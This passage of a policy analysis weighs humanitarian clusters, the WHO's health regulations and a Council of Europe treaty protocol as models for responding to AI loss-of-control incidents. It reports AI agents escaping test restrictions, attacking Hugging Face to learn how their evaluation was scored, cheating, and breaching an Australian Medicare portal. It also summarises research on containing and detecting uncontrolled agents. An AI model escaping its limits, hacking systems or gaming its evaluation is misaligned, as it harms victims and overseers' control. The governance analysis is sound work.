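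The duty to act as provider of last resort was looser for protection. The Committee wanted agencies to apply the concept there "in a differentiated manner", and in 2008 IASC divided the duty among agencies with particular expertise, such as UNICEF for children and the UN Mine Action Service for mines. The looser duty is awkward because the lack of protection for displaced people was a main reason for the reform. But it is understandable, since an agency that can truck water into a camp can't by itself stop a militia from attacking the camp.

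Critical gaps tend to open where roads are closed, fighting is heavy or donors have lost interest, so the conditions on access, security and funding excuse the lead agency in many of the cases that matter most. This raises doubt about whether the agency has a real duty. The guidance does not name anyone independent to decide whether a condition applies. Funding is the most doubtful condition, because an agency has some control over how it spends its unrestricted money and how hard it asks for more.

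The conditions are defensible, because an agency can't credibly promise to send staff under fire or spend money it doesn't have. It still has a duty to try, and to explain when it fails. Before 2005, no particular agency was responsible when a displaced family had no shelter, but afterwards the Humanitarian Coordinator could usually ask one named agency what had gone wrong. This is useful, but anyone who borrows the term "provider of last resort" for a text on AI should know that in humanitarian aid it doesn't guarantee that help will be provided.

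### Two evaluations and a reset

Agencies tried out the clusters after the Pakistan earthquake of October 2005, and the first evidence was discouraging. IASC's *Cluster Approach in the S.A. Earthquake* (2006) reports that few of the people evaluators interviewed could explain what a provider of last resort was. The terms of reference had not initially reached the field.

The Committee had also asked for an external evaluation after two years. Stoddard, Harmer and colleagues carried out the first phase, reported in *Cluster Approach Evaluation* (2007), examining how clusters were introduced and whether capacity, coverage and predictability had measurably improved. They found some systemic improvement in coordination, including in how agencies identified gaps, but little gain in accountability.

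Steets, Grünewald and colleagues (2010), in *Cluster Evaluation Report Phase II*, examined results in Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Myanmar, the occupied Palestinian territories and Uganda. They combined these country studies with global and regional interviews, a survey of humanitarian organisations and a document review. They found better coverage of needs in some fields and less duplication, but also found that clusters largely excluded national and local organisations. They judged that the benefits slightly outweighed the costs and shortcomings.

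"Slightly" seems about right for evidence of this kind, because nobody could observe the same crises without clusters and much of the information came from people assessing their own system. Organisations had also kept adapting the design to local needs and constraints, as GPPi's *Cluster Approach Evaluation II Synthesis Report* (2010) acknowledges, so the evaluators were studying several versions of it. The two evaluations reasonably support the claim that a named lead improves coordination, but they give much weaker support to the claim that it makes anyone accountable for failure.

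Funding has since become the main problem. In March 2025, after the United States and other donors had cut aid heavily, Emergency Relief Coordinator Tom Fletcher announced a "humanitarian reset". In June the UN narrowed its worldwide appeal to the most urgent needs, seeking $29 billion to help 114 million of the some 300 million people in need. The reset also included plans to merge clusters and give local organisations a larger role, which would address one of the criticisms from 2010. The cuts weaken the last-resort duty, because lead agencies have less money to fill gaps and can invoke the funding condition more often. An AI body that depended on voluntary contributions would face the same risk, perhaps just when its donors were competing hardest to build the technology.

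### What an AI emergency would require

Most research on emergency response to AI loss of control dates from 2025 and 2026. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, organises emergency response into the steps that cybersecurity teams already use: detection, verification, response and recovery. He divides the response step into containment and threat neutralisation. Containment stops a system from operating freely by denying it what it depends on, such as data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. Neutralisation removes the threat, and must happen before anyone lifts containment because the incident could otherwise start again.

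The right response depends on whether the system is working against the people trying to stop it. In an accident, such as when many agents interact faster than anyone can supervise them, automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash may be enough. An adversarial system can adapt, and might leave dormant copies on other devices or persuade people to help it. For this case, Gruetzemacher proposes measures that escalate with severity. They range from closer monitoring and isolation, through shutting down networks and computing, to cutting power on a scale that would itself be catastrophic in order to prevent human extinction. He also cites Vermeer of RAND, a US research organisation, who analysed global options that include shutting down the internet.

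Gruetzemacher's framework is conceptual, and nobody has tried it in practice. It covers only incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so the Hugging Face incident would probably fall below its threshold. It also leaves out detection and verification, which an international body would have to do first.

For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, open-source investigation and AI safety, and identified 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. The specialists had most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud providers that run frontier models, because an agent that relies on such a model has to send its requests there. The method works less well for agents that run entirely on local machines. Much of the best evidence is in companies' private records.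 Public sources, such as transcripts of odd behaviour that users post online, can also help, but Bollinger and colleagues concluded that on their own these cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

They found that no institution had all the necessary kinds of expertise, and proposed a federated international monitoring capability, independent of AI developers, that philanthropists could fund immediately. When they published in June 2026, they described their methods as untested because no real-world incident had been confirmed. The Hugging Face incident came weeks later, and investigators did depend on OpenAI's internal records.

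The table lists what a last-resort provider would have to supply, based on this work. The last column is an assessment of what existing mandates and resources allow.

| Item | What it would take | Could an international body supply it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Staff on call, current contacts at companies and ministries, exercises, circuit breakers | Staff, contacts and exercises, yes; only companies and states can install the circuit breakers |
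| Detection | Continuous monitoring of public sources and of cloud providers' traffic | Public sources only |
| Verification | Independent experts, logs and model access | Experts, yes; it has no right to the logs or models |
| Containment | Legal authority and technical means to stop agents, close accounts and isolate data centres or networks | No |
| Threat neutralisation | A search for surviving copies across companies and borders, and the power to remove them | No |
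| Recovery | Food, medicine and communications for affected people; repair of digital and power systems | Relief, within the limits of aid budgets; most repairs would fall to states and companies |

The literature concentrates on stopping the AI system, so recovery is easy to overlook. If a containment measure cut electricity or supply chains, the WFP and the WHO would have useful experience and equipment, and the existing humanitarian clusters could coordinate much of the relief, so a new AI body would not need to duplicate that capacity.

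### Who controls the means

The humanitarian model doesn't work for containment and neutralisation. When UNICEF has to fill a gap in water supply, it can buy tanks, hire trucks and send engineers if it has the money and access. In an AI emergency, the developer holds the model, the credentials and the logs, and it or a cloud company runs the machines. An international agency can't buy a substitute for the developer's ability to shut the model down. In July, OpenAI could stop the agents in its own cluster and Hugging Face could defend its own servers. If Hugging Face had called a provider of last resort on 12 July, a week before OpenAI detected anything suspicious on its side, the provider would have had to find out whose agents they were and then ask OpenAI to act.

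The access condition would therefore weaken the lead's duty far more in AI than in aid. It excuses an aid agency at particular places and times, but an AI body could invoke it in almost every serious case unless governments or developers had agreed to access in advance. It would make more sense to give the duty to contain an incident to those who can perform it, namely the developer, the cloud provider and the government of the country where the machines are. The international lead would call on them to act, check whether they had, and report publicly if they hadn't. This role is closer to UNHCR's in protection, where it also depends on governments and armed groups it doesn't control, than to UNICEF's in water.

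Another difference is that AI incidents can develop more quickly. Proposing a lead within 24 hours is fast after an earthquake, but the agents at OpenAI took only four hours to develop a general way to cheat. Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. States would therefore have to appoint a permanent AI lead and agree on its first steps in advance.

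Mistakes could also do more harm in an AI emergency than in aid work. An agency that sends too many water tanks wastes money, but an unnecessary shutdown of a power grid could kill people. A technical body could advise on a shutdown, but governments would have to authorise it. Aid agencies also work on the principle, affirmed by a 1991 General Assembly resolution, that the state where a disaster happens has the primary role in the response. That state normally has strong reasons to protect its own people. With AI, the country that hosts the data centre may suffer little while others suffer greatly, so its consent is a much less reliable basis for action.

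Of the six functions of a risk owner, the cluster model covers coordination most fully, because it provides a named lead, written tasks and a known first contact. It also establishes whom the lead answers to if it fails, though the sanctions are weak. The lead can fill gaps only where it controls the means to do so, which for AI would cover preparation, expert advice and relief. The model offers little for receiving and verifying reports, because aid agencies can confirm an earthquake without seeing a company's private logs. Activating a cluster resembles declaring an emergency, but it creates duties only for the aid organisations that have accepted them, so other governments need not change what they are doing.

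## The World Health Organization under the International Health Regulations

Unlike the humanitarian clusters, the International Health Regulations are a treaty that binds governments, and almost every state is a party. They give the WHO a task at each stage of a cross-border outbreak, from the first rumour to the end of the emergency, and set some deadlines in hours. They are the fullest working example of what a designated owner of a cross-border risk does. The WHO has applied them in their present form since 2007, with very uneven results.

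### SARS and the end of the disease list

States adopted the first version of the regulations in 1969 to cover six diseases. By 1981 they had cut the list to cholera, plague and yellow fever, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a notice from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Governments did not have to report outbreaks of any other disease to the WHO. The World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, called for a broader version in 1995, but the work went slowly.

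Severe acute respiratory syndrome, or SARS, made revising the Regulations urgent. The disease emerged in Guangdong province in southern China in November 2002, and the Chinese authorities first reported it to the WHO in February 2003. The Regulations had not required them to report it, because they covered only listed diseases and SARS was new. The WHO issued global alerts in March, although the Regulations gave it no clear authority to do so. SARS killed almost 800 people before health workers contained it that July. States agreed a thorough revision in May 2005, and it took effect two years later.

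The revision replaced the list with a general test for dangerous events, allowed the WHO to use unofficial information, and let its Director-General declare an emergency. An AI regime would need a general test from the start. If officials had drawn up a list of reportable AI incidents in 2025, few would have thought to include agents attacking another company to find out how their own evaluation was scored.

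### The procedure, article by article

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the amended text. Under Article 4, each state names a National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour and that gathers information from clinics, hospitals and other parts of government. Under Article 6, the state assesses events on its territory using the decision instrument in Annex 2.

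Four diseases require a report in all circumstances, according to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*. They are smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
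- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A state must notify the WHO if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. Some of the events it reports will turn out to be harmless. The questions are crude, but an official can answer them quickly and with incomplete information. Most definitions of loss of control are hard to apply that way.

Once a state has assessed an event as a possible international emergency, it has 24 hours to notify the WHO. It must then keep sending what it knows, such as laboratory results and the number of cases and deaths. Because the 24 hours start only after the assessment, a state can delay notification by assessing the event slowly. Annex 1 partly addresses this by expecting national authorities to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. If officials have too little information to complete the assessment, they should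 still keep the WHO informed and consult it (Article 8).

Under Article 9, the WHO can consider reports from any source, not only governments. In practice, these sources include newspapers, doctors and online mailing lists. The WHO must consult the state concerned before acting on such a report, and it can keep the source confidential only with good reason. States must also tell the WHO, within 24 hours as far as practicable, about evidence of a health risk outside their own territory if the evidence comes from imported or exported cases or contaminated goods.

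Under Article 10, the WHO asks the state to verify an unofficial report, and the state has 24 hours to reply and provide the public health information available to it. Article 1 defines verification as the state confirming the status of the event to the WHO, so the WHO relies on the party that may have the most to lose. The WHO can offer to help with an on-site assessment, but it has no right to enter the country. If the state refuses the offer and the risk is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states. Article 11 generally obliges the WHO to keep a state's own reports from other governments until certain conditions apply, such as confirmed international spread. This confidentiality makes early reporting safer for the state and makes the prospect of disclosure the WHO's main means of pressure.

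The Director-General determines whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern (Article 12). Such an event must be extraordinary, put other states at risk through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The Director-General first consults the affected state. If the two do not agree within 48 hours, the Director-General asks for the views of an Emergency Committee of experts, convened for the occasion under Article 48. If they agree, the Director-General still asks the committee what countries should do. Article 49 leaves the final decision to the Director-General, so neither the committee nor the affected state has a veto. In July 2022, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency although his committee had failed to reach a consensus.

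After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations on matters such as screening, isolation and travel (Article 15). They expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The recommendations are not binding, and Article 43 allows states to take stricter measures if they can justify them. The WHO also coordinates the international response under Article 13, but it can send a team only if the affected state requests one or accepts its offer.

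The WHO receives reports, declares emergencies and coordinates the response, but it can verify reports only with a government's help. Its duty to act as provider of last resort comes from its role as lead agency for health in the humanitarian clusters, not from the Regulations, and is subject to the usual conditions. The Regulations provide no penalty for a state that ignores its duties or for the WHO if it acts too late. In practice, experts hold both to account in reviews written afterwards.

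### Three declarations

The WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. Director-General Margaret Chan declared an emergency on 8 August, four and a half months later, when countries had reported about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking concluded in 2015 that the delay had been significant and unjustifiable. It found that the WHO had neither the capacity nor the culture for a full emergency response, and that nearly a quarter of member states had gone beyond the WHO's advice with travel bans and other measures. Such bans punish a country for reporting honestly, which discourages other governments from reporting future outbreaks.

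In another review, a committee convened under the Regulations blamed poor implementation more than the rules themselves. But a rule is partly at fault if most states can neglect it for years without consequence.

The WHO was quicker with COVID-19. On 31 December 2019 it picked up public reports of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and the next day it asked China for information. China provided it on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline in Article 10. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency. It met again on 30 January, and Tedros declared one the same day. By then there were about 7,800 confirmed cases, nearly all in China.

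The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, thought the declaration could have come at the first meeting. It was more critical of governments, most of which spent February waiting to see how the virus would spread. The panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice. A separate review committee concluded that weak compliance with the regulations, especially the duty to prepare, had helped prolong the pandemic.

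A week's delay matters when cases double every few days. But a declaration obliges governments to do very little, and those that ignored the one on 30 January might well have ignored one on 23 January too. The reviews make a stronger case for faster investigation and more binding duties than for faster declarations alone.

The most recent case supports this. On 15 May 2026 a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The virus causes a form of Ebola disease that had no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros consulted the governments of the Congo and Uganda, then declared an emergency before any committee had met. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) dates the decision to 17 May, although the WHO Regional Office for Africa gives 16 May. The statement gives evidence for each of the three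 criteria. At the time there were ten confirmed cases, two of them in Uganda, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that the committee met on 19 May and agreed, and that Tedros issued temporary recommendations on 22 May, a week after the laboratory result.

Uganda controlled the virus quickly and had detected no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The epidemic kept growing in the Congo. The August recommendations gave the country more detailed guidance on finding and treating cases, and added a section on mass gatherings and movement within the country (reproduced in WHO's *Second Meeting of the Ihr Emergency Committee*, 2026). By the committee's third meeting, on 17 November, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths.

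The fastest of the three declarations therefore didn't prevent a very large epidemic. Armed conflict and the lack of a vaccine partly explain this. Detection was probably also late, since the May statement warned that the outbreak might be much larger than detected. GeneXpert, a common testing platform, cannot detect this virus. The 24-hour rule doesn't help at that stage, because officials can't assess an event they haven't noticed.

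### The amendments and the states outside them

After COVID-19, states amended the Regulations twice. The United States started the process with a package of proposals in January 2022. The Assembly adopted the main set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025. They create a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency, for a communicable disease that calls for coordinated action by whole governments and that is spreading widely, exceeding the capacity of health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so. Each state must also designate a national authority to coordinate implementation.

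Other changes are modest. If a state refuses the WHO's help and the risk is serious, the WHO "should" now share its information with other states. The earlier text used "may". A new committee of states will discuss implementation but cannot enforce anything. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*, supporters of the Regulations had argued for years that poorer countries needed a funding mechanism. The amendments add one, but it coordinates existing sources of money and does not create a new fund.

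The Stocking panel recommended an intermediate level of alert in 2015, but states later rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events that fall short of an emergency. An AI regime should include an intermediate alert. If the only public alarm is the highest one, the person in charge has a reason to hesitate before raising it, and near misses get no formal response.

The legal method is more attractive. Under the WHO's constitution, health regulations bind every member state that does not object by a deadline, which for these amendments was ten months after the WHO notified governments. The amendments took effect for most states less than 16 months after adoption. By contrast, the separate Pandemic Agreement must be ratified before it can enter into force, as South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, points out. An opt-out rule binds states as a treaty does but does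 not have to wait for each parliament, so it would be quicker than a protocol. No current AI body has this power, and the WHO's power covers only health, so states would first have to agree a treaty that gave an AI body something similar.

Silence counts as consent under this rule, but states can still refuse, and eleven rejected the amendments. Seven of these, including Germany and Canada, said they needed their parliaments' approval first and could withdraw the rejection later. The United States, Argentina, Israel and Italy appear to have had political reasons. South Centre considers the rejections misguided and thinks the countries other than the United States were mainly concerned about national sovereignty.

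The United States has gone further by leaving the WHO. President Donald Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after formal notice. Leaving need not end the country's duty to report outbreaks, because Article 64 opens the Regulations to non-member states. But the WHO has lost a major funder, and the United States has lost its vote in the Assembly. The United States began the reform and is home to most of the leading AI companies, but it is now outside both the reform and the WHO.

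### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then turned to a Services Australia portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme.

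The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Services Australia told the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety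 Institute nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September and criticised OpenAI for the delay. He said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Suppose the Regulations had covered AI incidents and Australian officials had adapted the questions in Annex 2. The harm was slight, as far as anyone knows. The event was certainly unusual, since it may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. It arguably risked spreading internationally, because an American company's agent had caused the breach and OpenAI said its models had been active on several Australian government sites. Trade restrictions were unlikely. Answering yes on unusualness and international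 spread would have required Australia to report the event, even though it was nowhere near an international emergency.

The table shows when the duty to report would have begun. Its last row applies the rule for developers suggested in the discussion of loss of control, with a 24-hour deadline.

| Rule | Whom it would bind | When the clock would start | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6, for an event in Australia | The Australian government | 15 September, when Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability | 16 September |
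| Article 9, for evidence of a risk abroad | The US government | When it received evidence of the breach; no date is public | 24 hours later, as far as practicable |
| Article 10, after an unofficial report | The government that the international body asked | When the request arrived | 24 hours later |
| A duty on the developer | OpenAI | 12 August at the latest | 13 August |

The Regulations bind states, so under the first three rules OpenAI could have kept the facts to itself throughout August without breaching anything. Australia could not assess an event it didn't know about, and the company's knowledge did not become the US government's knowledge on 12 August. If the developer had been required to report, the report would have come four weeks earlier.

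It would not have helped during the first 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email, when neither OpenAI nor Australia seems to have noticed anything. Article 5 addresses the equivalent problem in health by requiring states to maintain the capacity to detect outbreaks. The AI version would require developers to monitor what their agents do on other people's systems, and perhaps to review old logs on a fixed schedule.

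The last delay was the least excusable. OpenAI sent a report about a government breach to a public inbox that the agency checked once a day. A focal point reachable at any hour, as in Article 4, needs little more than an address and a duty roster. States could copy this part of the Regulations without waiting for agreement on anything else.

### When a company holds the facts

The most serious objection to using the Regulations as a model is that they rely on states to report outbreaks on their territory, while the facts of an AI incident are in a company's logs. In an outbreak, a government can order doctors to report cases, send its own epidemiologists and test samples, but it may have no legal right to the logs of an AI company on its territory and no staff who can interpret them.

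Health ministries learn of most outbreaks from doctors, hospitals and laboratories, many of them private. National law requires them to report certain diseases, and the Regulations build on such laws. An AI regime would need similar laws requiring developers to report to a national office, which would then report to the international body. California's law is an early and partial example, although its reports go to a state agency with no duty to pass them on abroad.

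Motives for reporting are harder to deal with. A hospital that finds a new virus didn't create it and may gain some credit for raising the alarm, whereas a developer that finds a breach has usually caused it and can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Governments face a similar conflict of interest, because an honest report of an outbreak can reduce tourism and exports, and the record suggests that this delays their reports. An AI developer has this conflict and also holds the knowledge that a hospital would hold in an outbreak. A duty to report under domestic law, with penalties for lateness, would therefore matter more in AI than in health.

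Independent evidence is also scarcer for AI incidents than for outbreaks. A virus leaves samples in every country it reaches, so Uganda could confirm its own cases in May without anyone's permission. The victim of an AI agent has its server logs, and Australian staff could confirm that the vulnerability was real, but they needed OpenAI to tell them what task the agent had been given, what else it had attempted, and how many others like it were running. Under Article 1, verification means that a government confirms the facts to the international body. If the same definition applied to AI incidents, the government would often just be forwarding the company's account.

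AI incidents are in some ways easier to investigate than disease outbreaks. OpenAI could search old runs and find a breach that everyone had missed, whereas epidemiologists cannot replay the first weeks of an outbreak. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an inspector would have far fewer sites to visit than there are hospitals in a single large country. The evidence may be excellent if someone has the right to see it and a reason to look.

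The rule for which countries must report also needs to be different. An outbreak's location determines who must report it, but the Medicare breach involved at least the developer's country and the victim's, and the machines running the agent might have been in a third. The simplest solution would be to require all of these countries to report, and to have developers report to the international owner at the same time as to their own government. The owner would then learn of an incident even if the government wanted to keep it quiet, as it might when the company is important to its economy or army. But an international body can't impose this duty on a company directly, so the company's home state has to write it into law. For most frontier developers, that state is the United States.

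## A catastrophic-risk protocol to the Council of Europe's AI convention

The United States has already signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe Treaty Series No. 225). The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. States that join must address risks from private companies as well as from their own authorities. The convention lacks binding duties to report and contain incidents, which a protocol could add.

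### What the convention requires

The convention aims to keep everything people do with an AI system, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). It requires states to apply their existing obligations to AI and creates no new human rights.

Article 16, on risk and impact management, comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must reflect the severity and likelihood of harm, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require tests before a system's first use and after significant changes. Parties must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but each party decides that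 for itself.

The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) helps with interpretation but isn't authoritative. It adds duration and reversibility to the features of a risk that states should weigh, and suggests that testing may include access for independent auditors. Its comment on human oversight, which comes closest to addressing loss of control, says that systems should, where appropriate, respond to their operators and have built-in constraints they cannot override. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have failed this standard. But the comment concerns systems that make or inform decisions affecting people's rights, and the treaty never mentions loss of control.

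The convention is least strict about companies. States must apply it in full to public authorities and to contractors acting for them. For other private actors, each state chooses between applying the convention's main obligations and taking "other appropriate measures", which may be administrative or voluntary, according to the explanatory report. Norway chose the obligations and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the obligations to companies through its AI Act, and a draft EU decision on EU Monitor would implement the convention exclusively through that Act and other EU law. If the US ratified the convention, it could probably cite the voluntary commitments its companies have already made as its "other appropriate measures".

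A Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the states that have joined, will oversee the convention once it is in force. It can discuss how states apply the treaty, make non-binding recommendations, help settle disputes and consider additions to the text. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it when necessary, and must do so at the request of a majority of the parties or of the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body of member governments. Each party reports to the Conference on the measures it has taken to apply the treaty, within two years of joining and periodically after that.

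A body that receives routine reports every few years can't handle incidents that develop in hours. The Conference would perform only a small part of the first of a risk owner's six functions. Under Article 25, parties must exchange information about significant effects of AI on people's rights, including risks that arise in research and in companies, but only "as appropriate" and with no deadline. Nobody gains a right to demand evidence, declare an emergency or organise a response. Article 26 is a better foundation because it requires each party to have an independent oversight body with the powers, expertise and resources to do its job. States could turn these bodies into the national offices that receive incident reports.

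### Would the convention cover a model that escapes a test?

Three exclusions narrow the convention's scope. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still comply with international law. The convention does not apply to matters of national defence. It also excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", except where testing is done in a way that has "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Of the three, the research exclusion matters most for loss of control, because a developer may first discover dangerous behaviour in a model it has not released.

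The Hugging Face incident is a good case for trying out the exception because one of the two models involved was an unreleased prototype. The exception requires only a potential to interfere, so a state would not have to wait for harm to occur. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks behind network restrictions that the agents could get around, and Hugging Face hosts other people's data. A government could reasonably argue that such a test endangered privacy and property.

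The exception depends on how the developer carries out the test. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone in a closed environment, so it could argue that the escape was a failure of the test, not part of how it carried the test out. I would be surprised if a court accepted this after the agents had spent days outside their limits, but no court has interpreted the clause. The argument would be much stronger for a near miss, such as one in which a model tried to disable its monitoring and the developer stopped it inside the laboratory. That test may never have had the potential to affect anyone's rights, and the exclusion would probably apply.

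It is also unclear whether the convention covers models that a developer uses internally, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal, which was doing real work for the company. The convention does not define "made available for use". The Council of Europe's explanatory report pairs the phrase with "supply" in its list of stages in a system's life, which suggests handing the system to someone else. Internal use may therefore count as research until the developer releases the model. After release, the convention should in principle cover the system's design and development too, but this does not help with models that are never released.

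Even on the broadest reading, the exception would not have produced a report in July. It would have brought the test under a treaty that requires the state to address the risk but lets it choose how. The duty to exchange information is more useful here, because the research exclusion expressly does not affect it. Parties must already share information, "as appropriate", about risks from unreleased models. A protocol could replace that phrase with a defined type of incident and a deadline for sharing information about it.

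### Twenty-one signatories and one ratification

The convention is not in force. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June. On 23 October 2026, a status table kept by the Dutch government, Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, still listed 21 signatories and one ratification.

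The signatories are the EU, 15 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The 15 include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. No EU country has signed in its own name.

Five signatories must ratify the convention before it enters into force, and at least three of them must be member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member state. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states, and these will have to come from outside the EU unless some EU countries also sign. It will then enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the four ratifications arrived in December 2026, that would be 1 April 2027.

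It is discouraging that the signatories hadn't met such a low threshold after more than two years. A state that signs a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but it doesn't have to carry out the treaty's duties. The American signature therefore places no obligation on American developers. A protocol would also need a second round of signatures and ratifications.

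### How states would make a protocol

The convention has no article on protocols, but its preamble allows states to supplement it with "further instruments to address specific issues", and the Conference may consider "possible supplementation". The preamble in an earlier Council of Europe draft referred to "binding or non-binding instruments" for specific sectors. The final wording no longer mentions binding force, but "specific issues" better suits a risk that cuts across sectors. The lack of an article on protocols is not much of an obstacle, since the Council's Budapest Convention on cybercrime has none either and states have added two protocols to it.

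The parties could instead amend the convention itself, but every party would have to accept the change, so one government could block it. The drafters meant this procedure for minor changes and expected states to use amending protocols for major ones. An additional protocol, which adds duties only for the states that ratify it, would suit catastrophic risk better.

The Committee of Ministers would first give a committee of government experts a mandate to write the text. For the convention, it did so on 30 June 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert. Eleven non-member countries, including the United States and Japan, took part in the negotiations, along with the EU and 68 representatives of civil society and industry. In March 2024 the ministers' deputies agreed to send the draft to the Parliamentary Assembly for an opinion, as PACE's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence*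 (2024) records. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, a step that normally requires a two-thirds majority. At the same pace, a protocol with a mandate in January 2027 would open for signature in early 2029, about two years later, whereas Guterres asked in Bridgetown for a framework within a year.

The protocol's final clauses would determine who could join and how many ratifications it needed. If the drafters copied the convention's clauses, the protocol would be open to the Council's member states, the EU and the eleven non-member countries that helped write the convention. Once the protocol was in force, the Committee of Ministers could invite other countries, but only if every party consented. China would need such an invitation, and any party could block it.

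States have made protocols at very different speeds, as the dates below show.

| Protocol | Parent treaty opened | Protocol opened | Parent in force | Protocol in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, on substances that deplete the ozone layer | March 1985 | September 1987 | September 1988 | January 1989 |
| Protocol to the Oviedo Convention, on human cloning | April 1997 | January 1998 | December 1999 | March 2001 |
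| First protocol to the Budapest Convention, on racist and xenophobic material online | November 2001 | January 2003 | July 2004 | March 2006 |
| Second protocol to the Budapest Convention, on electronic evidence | November 2001 | May 2022 | July 2004 | Not by mid-2024 |

States opened the first three protocols before the parent treaty was in force, so they can start on a protocol before the AI convention is in force. But a state could ratify the cloning protocol only if it had already ratified the Oviedo Convention or did so at the same time. If the new protocol had a similar clause, the AI convention's slow progress would slow the protocol's ratification too.

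The cloning protocol is the most encouraging precedent. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. The Committee of Ministers adopted a ban on human cloning that November. The announcement had made the risk concrete, and the Council of Europe had a new treaty to attach the ban to. But the protocol prohibits a single act that hardly any government or company wanted to perform, and it didn't need inspectors, whereas a loss-of-control protocol would regulate AI work that rich companies do every day.

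The second Budapest protocol is probably a better guide to the effort involved. Negotiators spent about four years on how police in one country can get data from companies in another, a problem much like access to a developer's logs. Under the protocol, authorities in one party can order a service provider in another to disclose who is behind an account without going through the provider's government each time, unless that government has opted out. An AI protocol could usefully copy this by having each home state authorise the international body in advance to request logs directly from developers.

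An AI protocol could borrow two other features of the Montreal Protocol. That treaty could enter into force only after ratification by at least eleven parties representing two thirds of the world's estimated consumption of the controlled substances. An AI protocol could similarly require ratification by the home states of a certain share of frontier developers. This would prevent a treaty that bound only states with nothing to regulate, but it would also give the United States something close to a veto. The Montreal parties can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on substances the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every party without further ratification.

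The Council of Europe's newest protocol shows that its members will accept short deadlines. It updates a 2005 convention on criminal assets, and eight member states and the EU signed it the day it opened for signature, 14 October 2026. According to UA.News' *Monaco has signed the Council of Europe Protocol* (2026), states must set up specialised bodies and answer urgent requests within three days. Three days is slow for an AI incident but much faster than reporting every few years.

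### What a loss-of-control protocol would contain

The table sketches a possible protocol, using the triggers and duties suggested in earlier sections. The last column marks where an article would conflict with the parent convention.

| Article | What it would provide | Fit with the convention |
|---|---|---|
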